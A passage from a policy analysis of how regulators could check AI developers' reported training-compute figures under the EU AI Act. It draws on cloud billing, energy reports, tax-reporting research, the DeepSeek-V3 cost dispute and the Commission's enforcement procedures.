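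By the same arithmetic, an honest developer may file when it doesn't need to. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that its model will cross the threshold, expects the extra duties to cost €5 million, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the Commission would discover and fine a missed notification. With a turnover of €20 billion and a possible fine of €600 million, the expected cost of not notifying is 0.2 × 0.1 × €600 million, or €12 million. This is more than the cost of the extra duties, so the developer has a financial reason to notify. With a turnover of €100 million, the expected cost is only €300,000, so it has no financial reason to file as a precaution.

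### Lowering the figure lawfully

A developer can also lower its reported figure without lying. It can train a smaller model. It can pay people to write training data instead of generating it with another model, which, as Casper and colleagues point out, costs money but uses no compute. It can also use whichever permitted calculation gives the lower result. Casper and colleagues call this kind of gaming "creative compliance".

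Some of these choices are close to a false statement:

| Lawful, or at least arguable | False |
|---|---|
| Stopping a run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Continuing to 1.1 × 10^25 and reporting 9 × 10^24 |
| Leaving out failed experiments, as the Commission allows | Labelling part of the final training as an experiment |
| Reporting the lower of two reasonable estimates and naming the method | Reporting the lower one when the logs show that it is wrong |
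| Buying human-written data | Generating private data and leaving out the compute |

Casper and colleagues' main example of misleadingly narrow accounting is DeepSeek-V3, whose published cost left out the training of a teacher model. The Commission's counting rule also excludes a teacher's training, so a developer could leave it out of an EU filing without breaking the rule. Regulators who object to this would need to change the rule, because the filing would contain no false statement to punish. Casper and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for development cost, which would cover some developers that replace computation with expensive human work.

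### What the cloud provider stands to gain

In an ordinary rental, the provider wants to charge for every hour and the developer doesn't want to pay for hours it didn't get. Each has a reason to correct billing errors that favour the other, which makes billed hours more trustworthy than a figure prepared for a regulator.

A developer and its cloud provider may both want the reported compute figure to be low. The provider may fear losing a customer that accounts for much of its revenue, and it may also own part of that customer. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and it rents computing power to the company. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which rents computing power from both. In November 2025, Microsoft announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Nvidia announced one of up to $10 billion, and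 Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity.

A cloud provider that owns 27% of a developer would indirectly bear about €162 million of a €600 million fine on that developer, but would face no fine under the AI Act for its own false statement. A regulator should therefore ask a provider that has invested in the developer for the underlying usage records as well as a signed total. None of this is evidence that any of these providers would lie, and they would have a lot to lose if they did.

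A cloud provider would find it hard to falsify the number of hours. Its financial auditors check its revenue, so if it left out a million accelerator-hours, it would have about $2 million of revenue (at $2 an hour) with no recorded usage to match. It could more easily help a customer by staying vague about what the hours were for, or by declining to answer.

Providers can also have reasons to report too much. If a provider is liable for missing a reportable run but not for filing a needless report, it will tend to report doubtful cases and estimate compute on the high side. The US cloud rule proposed in 2024 would have created some of this pressure through fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. Google and Microsoft also compete with some of the developers they supply, so they might welcome regulation of a rival's model.

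### What tax reporting suggests

Tax authorities have long compared what people declare with what employers and banks report about them. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied how well this works in an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. A year later, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

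The audits found an evasion rate of about 40% for income that only the taxpayer reported, and well under 1% for income that a third party also reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income but had no detectable effect on third-party-reported income, where there was hardly any evasion to deter. In the United States, a 2012 Internal Revenue Service study found evasion of 56% where there was little or no third-party reporting and less than 5% where there was a lot.

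These gaps may overstate the effect of reporting itself, because third-party reporting was not assigned at random. It tends to cover wages and interest, which leave a paper trail anyway, more than cash earnings.

Employers and employees could in principle agree to report less and share the savings. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, offer a mathematical explanation of why large firms seldom manage this. Suppose each of N employees who know the true records has a small, independent chance ε of revealing them, through a quarrel, a bad conscience or a mistake. The probability that somebody does is

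1 − (1 − ε)^N

If the firm must then repay the evaded tax plus a fine of θ times that amount, evasion becomes unprofitable once (1 − ε)^N ≤ θ/(1 + θ). With a 1% chance of exposure per employee and a fine of half the evaded tax, this happens at about 110 informed employees. If only ten people know, the chance of exposure is about 10%, and evasion is profitable. In the model, complete evasion is also possible if every employee can credibly promise to keep quiet. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez note that firms planning to evade tax therefore have an incentive to limit who knows, and that illegal tax shelters often involve only a few accountants.

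The conditions behind this result hold only partly for training compute:

| Condition in tax | Does it hold for compute? |
|---|---|
| The third party needs accurate records for its own business | Yes, for billed hours |
| Many employees know the truth | Many know the size of a cluster, but few may know how the developer assigned its hours to models |
| Third parties report on everybody as a matter of routine | No, because cloud providers have no such duty |
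| The third party reports the amount that the law depends on | No, it reports hours and not training compute |
| The third party can do without any one taxpayer | Not always, because a developer may be a provider's largest customer |

The small number of companies is a disadvantage because a developer and its provider may expect to work together for years, and each can punish the other for speaking out. Both still have some alternatives. Providers as a group have plenty of other customers, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The small number also helps the regulator, which can question a dozen developers individually, while a tax authority has to match millions of forms.

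Employees at AI companies may have more reason to stay silent than those in the model. Many hold shares or options that would lose value if their employer got into trouble. The US tax authority pays informants 15–30% of the tax recovered in large cases, but the AI Act offers no such reward. It relies on the EU's general protections against retaliation, which Erben and colleagues think may need strengthening. If about ten people knew of a false compute figure, the 10% chance of exposure would deter the €20 billion developer in the earlier table but not the €100 million one.

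Kleven, Kreiner and Saez cite research from Ecuador on firms that the tax authority confronted with third-party evidence of higher sales. The firms declared the extra sales but also claimed almost as much in extra costs, which were harder to check. A developer whose hours a regulator can confirm might similarly adjust its utilisation figure or reclassify some of the hours as experiments, so checking the hours only helps if the regulator also checks the other inputs.

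### The dispute over DeepSeek's hours

Few developers publish compute figures that outsiders could test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies and found that only IBM and Writer, which mainly serve businesses, disclosed the compute for their final training run. AI21 Labs published a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes a yearly survey of AI, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems. Outsiders therefore can't use either formula on these models without guessing the inputs.

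DeepSeek was an exception, and its openness led to the best-known dispute about a compute figure. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave a total of 2.788 million accelerator-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Pre-training took 2.664 million of these hours, training on longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed $2 an hour, the total cost was $5.576 million. When DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, the low cost drew wide attention and many people suspected that the figure was false.

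*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent well over $500 million on hardware. This doesn't contradict the reported hours, because DeepSeek said that it trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4% of the estimated 50,000, and that its total excluded earlier research and experiments. Patel and colleagues objected mainly to people treating the cost of one run as the cost of developing the model.

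DeepSeek's reported GPU hours for V3 seem fairly plausible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the parameter formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI calculated that the reported hours implied utilisation of about 23%, assuming the slower version of the chip. With the faster version, it would be about 17%. Both figures are low, and utilisation would have been even lower if DeepSeek had secretly used more hours for the same training. Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a separate cost formula and predicted about 2.5 million hours, within roughly 10% of DeepSeek's total.

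However, these checks rely on DeepSeek's own account of its training data. Outsiders can count the parameters because the weights are public, but they can't count the tokens. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and hours as it reported, the implied utilisation would be the same. Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so there was probably no cloud bill to check the figures against. No legal duty depended on the figures either, because even double the reported compute would have been below 10^25 FLOP.

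Outside estimates are less reliable when a developer publishes less. Epoch AI estimated that turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1 cost about $1 million, but warned that it had to guess how many answers the model generated at each step. DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. If that figure is right, Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times too high. TechSpot also reports that R1 trained on 512 H800s for 80 hours. That is about 41,000 accelerator-hours, or $82,000 at $2 an hour, so the $294,000 presumably covers other stages too. Someone who compared the hours for one stage with the cost of all of them could easily suspect misreporting where there was none.

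As of December 2026, there appears to be no public, proven case of a developer or cloud provider giving a regulator a false compute figure. This is weak evidence that companies have been honest, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August, the US survey's answers were never published, and no authority is known to have routinely compared developers' figures with rental records.

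### Do models cluster just below the thresholds?

Misreporting might show up as a pattern across many models. Tax researchers look for "bunching", an unusual number of people declaring incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. A similar test for compute would compare the number of models reported slightly below 10^25 FLOP with the number reported slightly above it.

No published study appears to have tested whether models' training compute clusters just below regulatory thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from 10 at the start of 2026 to more than 200 by 2030, but it doesn't test for clustering. The test would be difficult now because so many compute figures are outside estimates. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model that took 9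 × 10^24 FLOP could appear anywhere between 4.5 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25, which would blur any cluster. The European Commission could run a more reliable test using the figures in developers' technical documentation.

Clustering wouldn't prove that developers were lying, since a developer can lawfully plan a run to finish just under the limit. In the Danish study, higher tax rates led to more evasion, but this effect was small compared with legal avoidance and other changes in behaviour. If developers respond in the same way, most of the models just below 10^25 FLOP will be there because their developers decided to stop training. The Commission would still need each model's accelerator-hours to find those that went over.

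## Working through a mismatch

A gap between a developer's compute figure and a cloud provider's records often has an innocent cause. An authority that finds a gap should take these steps in order, because each costs more and intrudes further than the one before:

1. Remove differences in what the two companies counted.
2. Ask the developer to account for every rented hour.
3. Look for evidence that comes from neither the developer's filing nor the provider's bill.
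4. Allege a false report only if no honest explanation fits.

In the earlier example, a developer rented 8,000 H100s for 90 days and reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. The bill lists 17.28 million accelerator-hours. At 40% utilisation, the reported training would account for only 6.25 million of them, so the authority has to find out what happened in the other 11.03 million.

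### Innocent causes

The cloud provider should first rule out its own mistakes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers add up all of a customer's jobs and compare the total with the hours billed. The authority can then check the common causes of a gap:

| Cause | Possible size on this cluster | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Different dates | 192,000 hours for each extra day on the bill | Compare the rental dates with the first and last checkpoints |
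| Number format | Doubles the FLOP estimate if the authority wrongly assumes 8-bit | Ask which format each phase used |
| Idle reservations | 1.92 million hours if all the chips wait ten days for data | Look at power readings |
| Failed runs | 1.92 million hours for a ten-day run on all the chips | Ask for the logs and the last checkpoint |
| Serving users | 2.16 million hours for 1,000 chips over 90 days | Compare with logs of user requests |
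| Resold hours | 1.08 million hours for 500 chips over 90 days | Ask the buyer to confirm |

Failed runs need the most care. The European Commission lets developers leave out failed experiments, but if a run crashed in its fourth week and the developer resumed from a checkpoint saved in the third, the compute from the first three weeks still counts.

The authority should compare hours before converting anything into FLOP, because the conversion itself can create a gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that two cautious assumptions contradict each other in training, namely that the operator got the best possible model FLOP utilisation and that model and hardware FLOP utilisation are equal. An authority that used one assumption for the total and the other for the declared jobs could find a false discrepancy.

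### Accounting for every hour

Ideally, the declared uses account for all the billed chip-hours. How much the developer can leave unexplained depends on how close its reported compute is to the threshold. In the example, another 0.7 million chip-hours of training at 40% utilisation would take the model past 10^25 FLOP, so the developer has to explain at least 96% of the billed hours. A developer that reported 5 × 10^24 FLOP from the same cluster could leave 20% unexplained and still be below the threshold.

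Suppose the developer's account does cover the whole bill. The authority then compares it with the provider's more detailed records, which might either support it or contradict it:

| Claimed use | Claimed hours | Records that clear the developer | Records that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training | 6.25 million | All 8,000 chips worked in step for 33 days | They worked in step for 78 days |
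| Experiments and abandoned runs | 6 million | Many separate jobs, totalling 6 million hours | Separate jobs totalling only 1 million hours |
| Serving users | 4 million | Outgoing traffic consistent with 4 million hours | Traffic consistent with 0.5 million hours |
| Idle | 1.03 million | Low power for 1.03 million hours | Low power for 0.78 million hours |

If the records support the account, the authority still needs to see measured utilisation, because 6.25 million hours would reach the threshold at about 44% utilisation. If the logs show 40%, the authority can close the case.

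If the records contradict the account, the final run took about 15 million hours, or 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The developer would then have described its hours wrongly, but its compute figure could still be right if utilisation was only 17%. That would be low for pre-training but possible for reinforcement learning.

### Tests that don't rely on the bill

The authority can ask for the model's active parameters and training tokens. If the developer declares 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the parameter formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the total it reported. The hardware estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP is 2.4 times as high. This gap needs an explanation, because honest estimates typically differ by a factor of about 1.4 and seldom by more than two.

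A match between the formulas would prove less than a mismatch. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot detect fraud by itself, since the developer supplies the inputs. If the developer had really trained the same model on 36 trillion tokens, training would have taken 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Dividing the energy used in training by the average power per chip gives the number of chip-hours. For the energy figure, Erben and colleagues suggest using the company's environmental reporting as well as the model's technical documentation. The environmental reporting could be especially useful because different staff may have written it for a different purpose.

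Suppose the environmental report says that training this model took 18 gigawatt-hours, or 18 million kilowatt-hours. Assume that each chip, with its share of the server, network and cooling, drew an average of 1.2 kilowatts:

18,000,000 kWh ÷ 1.2 kW = 15 million chip-hours

If the true average was between 1.05 and 1.5 kilowatts, the total is between 12 and 17 million hours. Even the low end is almost twice the 6.25 million that the developer claimed. This gap doesn't prove that the model crossed the threshold, because 12 million hours at 20% utilisation would be only 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

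The method also can't clear a developer this close to the threshold. If the report had given 7.5 gigawatt-hours, the range would be 5 to 7.1 million hours, which includes the 6.9 million needed to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A meter reading for the whole cluster would be little help, since it would also include electricity used for experiments and user requests.

Developers may also calculate energy use differently. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reports that, according to an internal document, the Commission put off work on a standard method for estimating it.

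**Benchmark results.** As developers use more parameters, data and pre-training compute, a language model's error in predicting unseen text falls smoothly, and that error helps predict its benchmark scores. Erben and colleagues suggest working backwards from scores to compute, for example in spot checks on models reported well below the threshold. This needs no confidential data, but there are several reasons not to trust the answer:

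- Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given score. If they cut it threefold a year, a score that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take about 2.2 × 10^24 in 2026. An authority relying on the 2024 relationship would overestimate the compute ninefold.
- Distillation and reinforcement learning can both raise scores for little extra compute, as with DistilBERT and probably OpenAI's o1.
- A developer can train a model to do badly on a test, which would make the estimate too low.

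An efficient developer can train a model that scores surprisingly high for its reported compute. A high score is therefore a reason to ask how the developer trained the model, but it isn't evidence of a false report. The answer may still change the compute total. If the developer says it used distillation, the authority should ask whether it counted the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher model.

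Interviews work best when the authority asks people in different jobs about the same simple fact. An engineer, a data manager and someone in finance should roughly agree on whether the final run lasted one month or nearly three. They may honestly disagree about total FLOP, because few will have calculated it.

Staff can also come forward on their own through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It accepts anonymous reports with supporting documents, and its secure inbox lets the AI Office ask staff follow-up questions without learning who they are. In this case, the office could ask for the run's start date, its internal name or a screenshot of the token count. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers among those who can use it. Legal protection against retaliation began on 2 August 2026, according to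 Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

The tool is for people with a professional connection to the developer, so it is less clear whether it covers a technician at an independent cloud company. Erben and colleagues want protection for cloud staff as well. A whistleblower can be wrong, for instance by mistaking a large experiment for part of the final run, so the authority should use a disclosure mainly to decide which records to request.

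### How big a gap should count?

Erben and colleagues suggest that a gap of more than tenfold between a developer's own hardware-based and parameter-based compute estimates would be evidence of non-compliance. A gap that large is a reasonable sign of a serious problem, but tenfold is too wide a margin for comparing a reported figure with cloud records. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used almost 9 × 10^25, nine times the EU threshold, without failing the test. In the 8,000-chip example, a developer using 16-bit training could not fail it, because the compute ceiling is only about seven times the reported figure.

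An authority using a twofold margin would flag some honest developers. If it assumed 40% utilisation for a run that achieved 20%, its compute estimate would be double the true figure even if every record was accurate.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that honest gaps follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that half of them are smaller than 1.4-fold, and that the authority's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The last column assumes that the authority estimates a dishonest developer's compute correctly.

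| Margin | Honest reports flagged as too low, per 1,000 | Largest run that could pass as 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | About 210 | 1.35 × 10^25 |
| 2-fold | About 80 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | About 14 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 5-fold | Fewer than 1 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | Almost none | 9 × 10^25 |

The real error rates could be quite different, because the 1.4-fold figure comes from only 23 models and developers with full records should have smaller errors. But no single margin works well. A 1.5-fold margin would flag about a fifth of honest developers, yet a model 35% over the threshold could still pass.

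A better approach is to set the margin by distance from the threshold, since a gap matters most when it could change which duties apply. For the EU threshold, it might look like this:

| Reported compute (FLOP) | Increase needed to reach 10^25 | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^24 | More than 10-fold | Makes random checks, and asks questions if the gap is more than 10-fold |
| 10^24 to 5 × 10^24 | 2- to 10-fold | Asks for an account of the hours if its own estimate is above the threshold |
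| 5 × 10^24 to 7.7 × 10^24 | 1.3- to 2-fold | Asks for measured utilisation and the hours in each phase |
| 7.7 × 10^24 to 10^25 | Less than 1.3-fold | Reconciles the whole bill, whatever the gap |
| Above 10^25 | None | Checks that the developer has notified, and pursues gaps only if they matter for another reason |

The boundary is 7.7 × 10^24 because adding the Commission's 30% error margin to that figure reaches the threshold. The 8,000-chip developer is above the boundary, so it would face a full reconciliation even if the first comparison looked fine. In every row, the margin determines which developers have to answer questions, but it doesn't show whether they lied.

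A developer that reported a much lower figure to avoid attention would have to explain away many more hours, and the random checks might catch it. The authority can't reconcile every bill. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that the AI Office has 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team, and they have many other duties to enforce.

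### Alleging a false report

Before it accuses the developer, the authority should write out what would have to be true for the report to be honest. In the version of the example where the records contradict the developer's account, 8,000 chips would have had to run in sync for 78 days at 17% utilisation. The energy figure doesn't rule this out, because those chips would use about 18 gigawatt-hours in 78 days. But if the training software's logs show 40% utilisation or 36 trillion tokens, no honest explanation remains for the compute figure.

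The European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 gives the developer a chance to reply before any fine. The Commission sends its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages, with evidence in annexes. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a formal decision. It can reopen the case if that decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, such as a false ledger from the developer.

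In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. A disputed compute figure would rarely be enough without evidence that the model was dangerous.

### Acting without settling the figure

Sometimes the authority will never learn the true figure, for example because the provider has deleted its usage data. The Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk under Article 52 of the AI Act, in one of two ways:

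- If it concludes that the model had high-impact capabilities and the developer failed to notify, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met that condition. The developer may also have to pay a fine.
- If it can't establish that, it can designate the model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The duties then apply only from the moment it informs the developer.

The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to make an equivalence decision. Better Regulation's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and training compute among them. The Commission can infer compute from other variables, such as the estimated cost of training, so an incomplete set of cloud bills could still be useful.

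This route avoids a long argument about utilisation, but it wouldn't punish a false report. It would also probably miss a model that crossed 10^25 FLOP but was otherwise unremarkable, which is tolerable if the aim is to supervise the most capable models. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, and may have more to dispute than usual because, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission also postponed more detailed rules on the designation criteria.

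The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*) can start the process by sending the AI Office an alert. It can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*), so it doesn't need to prove the compute figure first. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the members (Springlex, 2025), which would be 31 if all 60 seats are filled.

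The developer and the Commission might also settle the matter. A developer near the threshold could notify the Commission and argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, though it would have to meet the extra duties while the Commission decided. If the Commission has opened a formal dialogue about a systemic risk, it can make the developer's commitments legally binding. Lawfare compares this to EU competition cases that end without a finding that the company broke the law. Settling may be sensible when the two sides disagree about whether training used 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It would be a bad response to strong evidence of lying, because other developers would learn that a false report leaves them no worse off than an honest one.

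### Protecting the evidence

A full reconciliation shows the authority in detail how a company trains its models. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this requirement favours companies, because they can often obstruct access just by claiming that information is confidential.

The criticism is weaker for proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can make a company justify its confidentiality claim for each document and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The accused developer gets redacted copies of the documents cited against it. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts that it names can normally see the full file, but they may not share its contents with the developer.

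The authority can also reduce the risk by collecting less. It can ask the cloud provider for hours and power readings without telling it what the developer said the hours were for, since the provider may compete with the developer. It can inspect token counts and training logs on the developer's premises and take away only the totals and the fingerprints of the files. It should keep those records until the time limit for a fine has passed, on a separate system from the one that receives routine filings.
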